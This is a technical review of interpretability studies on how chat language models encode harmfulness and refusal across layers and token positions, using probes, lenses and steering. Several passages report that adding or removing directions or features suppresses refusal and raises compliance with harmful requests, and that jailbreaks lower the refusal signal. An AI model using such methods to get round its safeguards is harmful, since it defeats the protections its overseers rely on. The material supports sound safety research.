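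The words that scored highest on these probes are also odd. Shah and colleagues ranked words from 300 web-text prompts by their score on each probe. At layer 16, the weapons probe scored "the" at 0.94 and "terrorism" at 0.88, with the place name "Halifax" in between. A token's activation reflects the text before it, so "the" may have scored high because it followed violent text. Still, a probe trained on so few prompts is unlikely to separate harmfulness from the many other features those prompts share.

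### Prompts that share their alarming words

XSTest is designed to make keyword matching difficult. Its 200 unsafe prompts reuse alarming words from its 250 safe prompts. For example, the unsafe counterpart of "How can I kill a Python process?" is "How can I kill a person?".

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used it to train probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mainly to test whether a probe keeps working on its model's successors. Each base model had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on text from its larger R1 model. The unchanged probes worked about as well on the successors, with AUC on XSTest changing by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°.

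The same experiment included a check on wording. Each probe was scored on a kind of prompt it hadn't trained on, together with the unsafe counterparts, so it couldn't memorise which uses of "kill" are innocent. The base-model probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Word counts can't easily explain the probes' advantage of 0.15 to 0.20.

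It shrank on an independent set. OR-Bench contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation step judged safe, and the comparison set them against 655 toxic ones. The XSTest-trained text classifier scored 0.640 there:

| Base model | Probe AUC on OR-Bench | Advantage over text | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
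| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

Only the largest model kept its whole advantage. The last column shows the percentage of benign but harmful-sounding prompts that scored above the probe's default threshold. On ordinary Alpaca instructions the rate was at most 3%, so the false positives depend heavily on how dangerous a prompt sounds. Some of these prompts may be mislabeled, since OR-Bench's moderation can be wrong.

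*Matched pairs* also hold the topic fixed. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) had language models write pairs of requests on the same subject and in a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate, and reviewed every pair by hand. For example, the harmful request might be about deploying a piece of malware and the legitimate one about analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained difference-of-means readouts on five models' activations for 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and gave the same prompts to two text-only classifiers.

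| Readout | AUC, AdvBench against safe XSTest | AUC, 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (five models) | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 |

On the broad test, activation probes and text classifiers perform about equally well. On matched pairs, the text classifiers fall nearly to chance, while the activation probes keep a moderate signal. The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the original thresholds also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless partners, presumably because of the shared topic. A probe can therefore rank two requests about malware correctly and still classify both as harmful.

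When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, activations from three models separated harmful from legitimate requests in held-out pairs with an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995. However, text-only classifiers trained the same way reached 0.865 to 0.955 across four collections of pairs, and on the main 70 pairs the activations gave no measurable gain over text. Legitimate requests probably have their own vocabulary, such as "analyse" or "authorised", which a text classifier can learn from enough pairs.

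### What other controls rule out

A shuffled-label test, such as the one by Weng and colleagues, guards against a probe that fits noise. It doesn't rule out a probe that reads only the wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to words as well as their link to harm. A keyword detector would fall to chance on shuffled labels, just as a harm detector would.

Schwarz kept all the scores but shuffled the pairs, comparing harmful requests with the harmless partners of other requests in the same category. For four of the five models, the true pairs were in the right order more often than the shuffled ones. This suggests that part of the score depends on the specific topic and cancels out when both requests share it.

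In a *control task*, researchers train a probe to predict a property that has nothing to do with harm. If that probe does as well as the harmfulness probe, high accuracy on harmfulness is unremarkable. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers that distinguished GPT-4's prompts from Claude's came close to this. The base-to-successor study built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", but used them to judge rotation. Distillation rotated them about as far as it rotated the safe-to-unsafe direction, so the rotation isn't specific to harm.

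Word counts are also a weak baseline. Mishra and colleagues added one that uses *sentence embeddings*, vectors that a small separate model computes to represent the meaning of a whole sentence. Their test set contained 2,248 reworded requests, including harmful ones phrased in technical terms or placed inside a persuasive argument, and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. They trained all classifiers on the same 2,000 examples per class, and the probes used the last instruction token of 15 chat models.

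| Classifier | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.809 |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 |

The probe outperformed the classifier on word counts but only matched the linear classifier on sentence embeddings. Sentence embeddings capture some meaning too, so this result doesn't show that the probe only detects keywords. But it weakens the case that a large model's activations contain a much richer judgement of harm, at least one that a linear probe can find at that token. The exception was the persuasively framed requests, where the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's and the probe was ahead in all 15 models.

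Cross-dataset tests train a probe on some datasets and test it on others, so it can't succeed by learning the quirks of a single dataset. The results look worse in accuracy than in AUC. Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on Alpaca and the BeaverTails harmful questions, flagged only 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, Llama probes trained with one dataset held out at a time had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.98 on AdvBench. The comparison is loose because the training data differ, but the low accuracy is probably due in part to a decision threshold that doesn't fit the new datasets.

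Averaging over many benchmarks can also hide the problem. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks and attributes the high average AUC mainly to prompts with obvious wording. The best single-layer probe had an AUC of 0.941 overall but only 0.868 on three harder benchmarks. When whole benchmarks were held out, directions based on class means continued to separate the classes on the hard ones more reliably than fitted boundaries did. The fitted boundaries seem to have picked up incidental features of the training mixture.

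### Does the advantage over wording grow with depth?

A text-only classifier has the same score regardless of which layer the probe uses, so the probe's advantage over it grows with depth whenever the probe's own AUC grows on prompts with controlled wording. Testing for this requires measuring that AUC at every layer. None of these studies reports the full set of measurements alongside a text-only baseline, though several report parts of the comparison.

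Wang and colleagues compared three layers, using probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails and tested on AdvBench:

| Layer | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0% | 23.3% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 38.4% | 31.7% | 46.0% |
| Last | 34.2% | 41.7% | 43.4% |

They stress that all three layers fail badly, but the first is 8 to 18 points worse than the later two in every model, compared with 2 to 6 points on familiar data. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so the probes at the later layers may simply flag more prompts, harmful or not.

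Shah and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to that problem because it also included harmless prompts, which were GSM8K mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on HarmBench was highest in the intermediate layers and fell towards the first and last layers, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed high in almost every layer. However, mathematics problems are easy to tell from harmful requests. The pattern was also much weaker in Qwen2-7B, where the probes missed most of the HarmBench prompts.

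The choice of layers in the base-to-successor study supports the same conclusion. For each of four models and eight held-out groups of XSTest prompts, the study picked the layer that best separated harmful from safe prompts in the remaining groups, again scoring each group without training on it. None of the 32 choices fell in the first third of the network, and the earliest was layer 12 of 32, in Llama-3.1-8B. These choices show which layers performed best, but not how much worse the early layers were. The study tested every layer, but its layer-by-layer plots show the change in AUC between a base model and its successor, not the AUC itself.

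Balani and Panda make the most direct comparison of depth in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. With AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, the best layer was 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. With XSTest prompts, the best layers were 23 and 20, respectively. They argue that a real concept takes more computation than a surface cue.

The peak layers that Balani and Panda report are uncertain. The AUC at the best layer was 1.000 on the easy prompts and at least 0.997 on XSTest, so many layers may have been practically tied. The XSTest score is also suspiciously high, since probes trained on instruction-tuned models in the base-to-successor study reached only 0.90 to 0.95 when whole kinds of prompt were held out. Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, which puts similar prompts in both the training and test sets, and this could let a probe learn to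 recognize the kinds of prompt instead of harmfulness.

They also applied the English-trained probes to translations, where English keywords are of little use. On XSTest the Qwen probe scored 0.993 in French and 0.964 in Mandarin, but 0.561 in Amharic. So by layer 23 the activations encode something about these requests that stays the same across languages, at least those the model knows well. This may not be a general judgement of harm, because the test prompts were translations of the training prompts.

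*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes had the most trouble recovering token identity around the middle half of the network, not at its end. The representations also failed tests of lexical influence most often at these depths. Wording can thus affect a middle layer even when a probe can't easily identify the words, and a good harmfulness probe there may still depend on wording.

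The evidence suggests that the probe's advantage over wording alone is smaller in the first layer than in the middle of the network. Whether it keeps growing beyond the middle has not been measured. In the three-layer comparison, the last layer beat the middle one in Llama but not in Gemma or Qwen. Testing probes at every layer on XSTest or matched pairs, with whole kinds of prompt held out, would settle the question.

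## How does the answer change with the token at which activations are read?

Most of the layer profiles so far come from a single token position. A model has activations at every layer for each token, and the same model can give a different layer profile when the activations are read at a different token.

Researchers don't all read activations at the same token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate refusal direction with the strongest measured effect on refusal. In Llama-2 7B, this direction came from the last prompt token at layer 14 of 32. In Llama-3 8B, it came from layer 12 of 32 at the fifth token from the end, the marker that closes the user's turn directly after the instruction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) likewise reads the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B.

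The names of token positions also vary between papers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) calls the marker after the user's text in Llama-2 a "final instruction token" position, while Zhao and colleagues count the same marker as part of the template.

### Refusal without the closing template tokens

Zhao and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the last instruction token and the last prompt token, using three chat models. They began by sending AdvBench requests with and without the template tokens that normally follow the instruction:

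| Model | Refusal rate, full template | Refusal rate, closing tokens absent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The request is the same in both conditions, and the last instruction token can already attend to all of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the models may not form refusal signals until they process the template tokens.

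The drop suggests that these tokens contribute to refusal, but most refusals remain without them, so the models can often refuse from the instruction alone. The shortened prompt is also unusual input because nothing in it marks the end of the user's turn, and a model may just continue the text. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 was given a request for a tutorial on manipulating people and produced what looks like the opening of an article about magic tricks.

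Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* by keeping the template in place. They compared harmful and harmless instructions of equal length in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful instructions, attention from the last position shifted from the instruction towards the template. Replacing activations with those from a harmless prompt affected the models' initial tendency to comply more in the template region than in the instruction region.

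### Grouping by harmfulness or by refusal

To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues calculated two average activations at every layer. One average came from harmful prompts that the model refused, drawn from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The other came from harmless prompts that it answered, drawn from Alpaca and XSTest. They then scored the activation h of each test prompt by its cosine similarity to the two averages:

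s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

For example, if the cosines are 0.71 and 0.66, s is 0.05 and the prompt belongs with the refused harmful group. If s is negative, the prompt belongs with the accepted harmless group.

To see whether the score follows harmfulness or refusal, they tested harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For example, Llama-3 refused the harmless question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

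| Test prompt | Score if activations group by harmfulness | Score if activations group by refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive |

At the last instruction token, the average scores tracked harmfulness across the layers in all three models. Accepted harmful prompts mostly grouped with refused harmful prompts, and refused harmless prompts with accepted harmless ones.

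At the last prompt token, the pattern reversed and the scores followed refusal. The reversal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 is less capable and needs more layers to reach a refusal decision. They didn't test this, and the models also differ in training and templates.

The researchers also scored every position from just before the last instruction token to the end of the template, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mismatched prompt fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models.

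### How much the grouping shows

This comparison is more convincing for the harmless prompts than for the harmful ones. The refused harmless prompts all come from XSTest, whose accepted prompts helped form the harmless average, so shared phrasing could explain why they group with harmless prompts at the last instruction token. Shared phrasing does not as easily explain why they move to the other group at the last prompt token, because the wording of the instructions is the same.

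The data for the harmful half may be flawed. With the full template, the models refused almost all of AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues added Sorry-Bench, which has harmful requests in 44 categories, to find enough that the models accepted. Accepted requests were easier to find for the last instruction token, because there they used requests that the models answered without the closing template tokens. The two positions may therefore have had different mixes of harmful prompts. If more of the accepted prompts at the last instruction token came from AdvBench, they would resemble the refused harmful prompts in wording as well as in harmfulness.

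A later experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much this matters. Zhao and colleagues averaged s over all layers at the last instruction token and used its sign to classify individual prompts. The accepted harmful prompts came from Sorry-Bench and the refused harmless ones from XSTest:

| Model | Accepted harmful prompts classified as harmful | Refused harmless prompts classified as harmless |
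|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama-3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the accepted harmful prompts fell on the harmless side. The averages over prompts don't show this, because an average can be positive even when many individual scores are negative. Some of the misclassified requests may be only mildly harmful, which would also help explain why the models answered them. Even so, the claim that the last instruction token encodes harmfulness regardless of the model's response is much better supported for Llama-2 than for the other two.

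The threshold of zero is another weakness. It assigns each prompt to the average that is closer in angle, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may not be zero because the groups overlap. The choice of threshold affects any onset layer taken from the curves. If the average score rises by 0.01 per layer, moving the threshold by 0.03 moves the onset by three layers.

The score also measures only which property influences the cosines more. Harmfulness could still be linearly decodable at the last prompt token, along a direction that contributes little to s. Training a probe to separate accepted harmful prompts from accepted harmless ones at that token would test this directly.

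The last instruction token also poses a problem because it differs between prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much of the variation along the harm direction depends on which token ends the instruction, and found that this token explained the projections in 71 of 75 training runs. Harmful and harmless datasets can differ in how their instructions end. In the five-prompt samples that Arditi and colleagues print, two of the harmless instructions end in a full stop and none of the harmful ones do. The last prompt token avoids this problem, although attention can still carry information about punctuation to it.

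### The reply-inversion test

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also used *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations. At each layer, they steered the activations of harmless requests with either the harmfulness direction, taken from the last instruction token, or the refusal direction, taken from the last prompt token.

Both directions could make the models refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the harmless requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

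These results don't rule out that the harmfulness direction is just another refusal direction. The average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2, but different directions can have the same effect. One experiment therefore used a task in which harmfulness and refusal should push the model towards opposite answers. Each request was followed by a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Treating the request as more harmful should move the model towards "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to produce refusal words should keep it at "No".

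In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report consistent results for Llama-3. If the harmfulness direction only promoted refusal words, adding it should have made "No" more likely. This test therefore rules out that explanation, which the grouping and ordinary steering results did not.

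The comparison isn't fully matched, though, because the harmfulness direction was added only to tokens before the question, while the refusal direction was added to all input tokens, including the template. The refusal direction had almost no effect when it was added only to the instruction tokens. Under similar conditions, then, the evidence is that the harmfulness direction changes the answer and the refusal direction barely does. This still distinguishes the two directions, but it doesn't show that they have opposite effects.

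In a better-controlled version of the test, Zhao and colleagues computed directions at several token positions and added each one to the same tokens before the question, so that only the source of the direction varied. The direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama-3.

A "No" in this task also differs from an ordinary refusal, because it correctly answers a question about a harmless request instead of declining to help. The refusal direction may promote negative replies in general, which fits Zhao and colleagues' description of it as encoding surface-level refusal signals. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because some responded to the original request instead of the question.

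The test shows that the harmfulness direction affects the models' answers when they are asked about harm, but it doesn't show that they rely on this direction to decide whether to refuse an ordinary request.

### One refusal direction, several harmfulness directions

The two positions also differ in how much their directions depend on the type of harm. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of harmful request. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

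This difference also affected the reply-inversion test. On requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction led to "No" in every case at the best layer. Subtracting the political campaigning direction did so in 32% of cases, and subtracting the average direction across all categories did so in 52%. A layer profile based on one general harmfulness direction may therefore understate how decodable a particular type of harm is, with a greater risk at the last instruction token than at the last prompt token.

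### Do newer and larger models show the same split?

Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and present their findings as proof that the separation can exist. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later measured the cosine between the directions from the two positions at every layer of newer models, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

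In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaked near layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28, so the choice of token affects the direction less in the middle of the model than in its later layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose sharply only at layer 28.

Among five model families, Chua and colleagues found the cleanest separation in Llama and Gemma and described Mistral and Qwen as more entangled. That description of Qwen is hard to reconcile with the low cosine similarities they report for most of its layers.

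They also compared Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a score that combines the separation in the prompt with similar measurements from the reply. The two models' curves overlapped when plotted against relative depth, which suggests that the separation persists in larger models. However, a low cosine between the two directions can't establish that one tracks harmfulness and the other refusal. Some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains high, which offers some further support for that interpretation.

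### Two profiles from one model

Two papers can therefore report different ranges of layers for the same model without either being wrong. Suppose a test set contains 150 harmful prompts, of which the model refuses 100, and 150 harmless prompts, of which it refuses 50. Suppose also that activations at the last instruction token encode harmfulness perfectly at every layer, while activations at the last prompt token encode harmfulness in early layers and only refusal in later ones.

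A probe for harmfulness at the last instruction token would have an AUC of 1 at every layer. At the last prompt token, the AUC would start at 1 and then fall. Once only refusal could be decoded there, a harmful prompt would score above a harmless one in 4/9 of pairs, those where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Another 4/9 of pairs would tie, and ties count half, so the AUC would be 4/9 + 2/9, or 0.67. A paper using the last instruction token would report that harmfulness stays readable to the last layer, and one using the last prompt token would report that it fades in the middle layers.

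The disagreement would almost vanish on a set of blunt requests and everyday instructions, where the two labels nearly coincide. Studies that average activations over several tokens combine several columns of the grid. In models that reason before answering, the grid also includes the reasoning tokens. Comparing layer bands between papers therefore requires matching the token position as well as the model and the prompts.

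## At which layers does refusal take shape?

The model computes the first word of its reply at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Most studies of how refusal forms therefore convert the activations there at each layer into scores for possible next words and look for the layer at which words like "sorry" begin to score highest. This layer is usually much deeper than the one at which a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts, but the method may account for part of the gap.

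### The logit lens and the tuned lens

After its last layer, a model turns the residual stream into next-token scores in two steps. It rescales the vector to a standard size, which is the final normalisation φ. It then takes the dot product of the result with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. These stored vectors are the rows of the output matrix W, so the scores for a stream vector h are

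z = W φ(h)

A last operation, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total to give probabilities.

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to the stream at an earlier layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. The steps can be applied at any layer because the stream always has the same number of coordinates.

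The lens is unreliable in early layers because the output matrix is fitted to the last layer. Later layers may add roughly the same vector for every prompt, for example one that raises the score of "the" by 6. The lens leaves out that addition, so its early scores would be off by roughly the same amount for every prompt, making the rankings wrong. Early layers may also hold information in directions that have no effect on the output scores, or that raise the scores of unrelated words, until later modules convert it. When Zhou and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2-7B-chat, the first few layers produced meaningless tokens.

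The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for these differences by adding a learned translation at each layer. In the notation of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, the predicted probabilities at layer l are

pₗ = softmax(W φ(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The vector bₗ can supply what later layers add on average, and the matrix Aₗ can move information into the directions that the output matrix uses. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts both to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pₗ and the model's final prediction. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

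This correction can make the tuned lens place refusal at too early a layer, whereas the logit lens can place it too late. Training teaches the tuned lens to use anything in the stream that predicts the eventual output, whether or not the model has begun to turn it into words. If harmfulness at layer 8 reliably predicts a reply that opens with "I can't", the lens at layer 8 can learn to translate harmfulness into "I".

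### Emotional words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens in 2024 to follow up their finding that weak classifiers detect harmful prompts in early layers. In Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, the logit lens typically showed emotionally positive words for harmless prompts and emotionally negative words for harmful ones around layers 16 to 24. In the last layers, it instead showed the opening words of an answer or a refusal.

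In the base model, by contrast, the middle layers produced the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of prompt. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to recognise harm during pre-training, and that safety training then links this recognition to negative emotion and finally to refusal.

The lens would show the same sequence of words if the model were gradually strengthening a refusal, so the emotional words may not be a separate stage. Words with related meanings often have similar vectors in the output matrix, so a residual stream that is partway to "sorry" or "unfortunately" could also produce high scores for other negative words.

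To compare models, Zhou and colleagues defined a measure of how similar the lens readings are across prompts. For each of N harmful prompts, they took the k tokens with the highest scores at layer l. They counted how many of these lists contained each token, f(t), and selected the k most common tokens, Tₗ. The *Top-K Intermediate Consistency* is the average share of prompts whose lists contain these tokens:

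Cₗ = (1/k) Σ f(t)/N, summed over the tokens t in Tₗ

Suppose k is 5 and the five most common tokens appear in the lists of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 out of 100 prompts. The consistency is then 0.70.

They averaged this measure over eight middle layers in each of seven chat models and compared it with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model carried out. The correlation was −0.516 for plain harmful prompts and −0.810 for jailbreaks, so models with more consistent middle layers tended to carry out fewer harmful prompts. The values in the paper's table give slightly weaker correlations of about −0.46 and −0.80.

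Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation well. The usual 95% confidence interval is −0.91 to 0.39 for the first and −0.97 to −0.15 for the second. The models also fall into two groups. The three Llama models had consistencies of 0.54 to 0.81, and jailbreaks succeeded against them less than 5% of the time. The four Vicuna and Mistral models had consistencies of 0.25 to 0.48 and jailbreak success rates of 48% to 73%. Among these four, the correlation is weakly positive, at 0.24, so the overall correlation mostly reflects the difference between the Llama models and the others.

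The measure also doesn't test for emotion. A model that ranks "answer" and four other formatting words highest for every prompt would have a perfect consistency of 1. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful in the same words will also tend to have consistent readings, and its attack success rate will be low. Uniform refusals alone would then produce some correlation between consistency and attack success rate.

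### When "sorry" becomes the top prediction

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. In each reply, they tracked the rank of "sorry" and of the first word or word fragment that stated the refusal, such as "cannot" or the "can" in "can't".

| Replies in which the word ranked first | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Last layer |
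|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| "Cannot", "can" or "don" | 0 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

In every case, "Sorry" became the top-ranked prediction at layer 22 or 23, about 80% to 85% of the way through the model. Howard and colleagues caution that this shows where particular words become the leading prediction, not where the model decides to refuse.

The readings also call for caution because they were taken inside the reply. All 17 replies began "I'm sorry, but I", so the model had already written "I'm" and begun to refuse when the lens measured the rank of "sorry". The late rise may only show the depth at which this model settles on any next word. Applying the lens to ordinary words in helpful replies would test this.

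Relevant information is also available in the same model at earlier layers and earlier in the text. Howard and colleagues trained probes at the last prompt token to distinguish ten categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. The average AUC was already 0.903 after the first layer and reached only 0.937 at layer 22, though much of the early score could come from wording. In a separate test of seven models, a probe at the last prompt token, before the model had written any of its reply, predicted whether it would refuse, with an AUC of 0.992 to 0.996.

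Refusal appears more gradually with the tuned lens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* applied this lens to open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Since refusals in Llama-3.1-8B almost always begin with "I", the study tracked the probability of "I" at the last prompt token. The probability rose over layers 11 to 25 of 32, and rose higher for questions the model usually refused than for those it never refused. In Qwen3-8B, where the study counted both "I" and "As", the probability rose over layers 16 to 35 of 36.

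These tokens are better evidence of refusal in Llama than in Qwen3. Across all sampled replies, 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies began with "I". Refusals were about a tenth of Llama's replies, so 87% of its replies beginning with "I" were refusals. In Qwen3, refusals were much rarer, and only about 60% of the replies beginning with "I" or "As" were refusals.

The layer where the tuned-lens probability starts to rise can't be compared directly with the layer where "sorry" becomes the most likely token in Qwen2.5. The two results come from different models and positions, and a token's probability can rise for many layers before it becomes the highest.

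### From content to refusal language in Gemma

A lens shows only which words an activation supports. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) instead looked at *features* in Gemma-2-9B-IT. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers can often describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

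Khindkar and Povarova ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on neutral ones. At layer 9 of 42, the top features mostly concerned procedures, with descriptions such as "step-by-step guides" and "chemical reactions". At layer 31, they concerned refusal language, such as "apologies and expressions of regret". Khindkar and Povarova interpret this as a progression from recognising content to producing a refusal.

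The layer 9 features may reflect the form of the prompts more than their harmfulness. Khindkar and Povarova ranked the features using only ten harmful and ten neutral prompts. Several of the harmful prompts ask for instructions or a step-by-step guide, while the neutral ones are mostly factual questions such as "What is the speed of light?". A feature for step-by-step guides would separate these sets even if every guide were harmless. They also examined only three layers, so the change to refusal language could have happened anywhere between layers 9 and 31.

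At layer 20, halfway through the model, three of the 15 highest-ranked features directly concerned harm, and most of the others concerned subject areas or forms of discourse. Yet when Khindkar and Povarova switched off the layer's 250 highest-ranked features, the model's average compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with a change of only 0.05 in the same test at layer 9. Refusal therefore already depended on layer 20 features that mostly don't describe refusal language. The test used 20 prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.50 excludes zero.

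### Which modules add harm information and which add refusal words

Weng and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of harmfulness and refusal across layers, using 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

For harmfulness, they trained separate probes on the attention output and the MLP output at each layer. The AUC, averaged over layers, was higher for attention in all 36 models. The gap was largest in early layers and narrowed with depth. They then measured whether each output makes the stream itself easier to classify. With xₗ for the stream entering layer l, x′ₗ after attention and xₗ₊₁ after the MLP, the gains are

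attention gain = AUC(x′ₗ) − AUC(xₗ)

MLP gain = AUC(xₗ₊₁) − AUC(x′ₗ)

Attention produced positive gains, mostly in the early layers, while MLP gains stayed near zero or slightly below. The MLPs' outputs contained information about harm, but that information was probably already in their input from the residual stream. This fits the architecture, because only attention can bring information from the user's request to a template token. The small gains in late layers are harder to interpret because AUC cannot exceed 1.

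For refusal, Weng and colleagues used the logit lens. They chose a set R of tokens that open refusals and a set C of tokens that open compliant replies. If zₜ is the lens score of token t, their *Refusal Evidence Score* is

RES(h) = log Σ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ exp(z꜀)

The first sum covers the tokens r in R and the second covers the tokens c in C. The score is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal opening against a compliant one. If the refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and the compliance tokens 0.2, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score is log 3, or 1.10.

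The *Refusal Writing Score* is the change in RES when a module adds its output. For an MLP this is RES(xₗ₊₁) − RES(x′ₗ), and for attention it is RES(x′ₗ) − RES(xₗ). Because a module might push every reply towards refusal words, Weng and colleagues subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. An MLP that raises RES by an average of 2.0 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones has a harm-selective writing score of 1.5.

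In all 18 chat models, MLPs contributed more harm-selective refusal evidence in total than attention did. The largest contributions came near the end of the network. Post-training increased the MLP total in every pair but didn't systematically make the probes better at detecting harm. In this sense, it mainly strengthened the link from harm to refusal words.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Each module's writing score is the difference between two successive RES values, so the scores add up to the last RES value minus the first. The last template token has the same embedding for every prompt, so the difference between the two groups starts at zero. The combined writing of all modules must therefore equal the difference between the groups in the model's final output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention contributed −0.05 and the MLPs 12.32, for a total of 12.27. This means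 the odds of a refusal opening were typically about 200,000 times higher for harmful prompts.

As expected, post-training increases the combined writing, since a chat model needs a large total to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. How this total divides between modules and layers is more informative.

That division doesn't depend much on the choice of refusal words. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement in three models with four vocabularies, including two derived from each model's own refusals. The MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the largest MLP contribution came from the last layer in 11 of 12. They also compared refusal words with 16 control vocabularies. In chat models, MLPs wrote 4.2 times as much positive harm-selective evidence for refusal words as for a typical control vocabulary, compared with 1.1 times in base models.

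### How late is refusal writing?

Weng and colleagues calculated how much of the total positive MLP contribution came from the final quarter of the network. The median share was 23% in base models and 64% in chat models. An even spread across layers would give about 25%, so the base models showed no late concentration.

But the base and chat models received different inputs in this comparison. The chat models read the request in their chat template, while the base models read it without the assistant's turn marker at the end. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues gave six pairs the same plain-text prompt, ending in a cue for the assistant's response:

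| Model | MLP writing, base | MLP writing, chat | Final-quarter share, base | Final-quarter share, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
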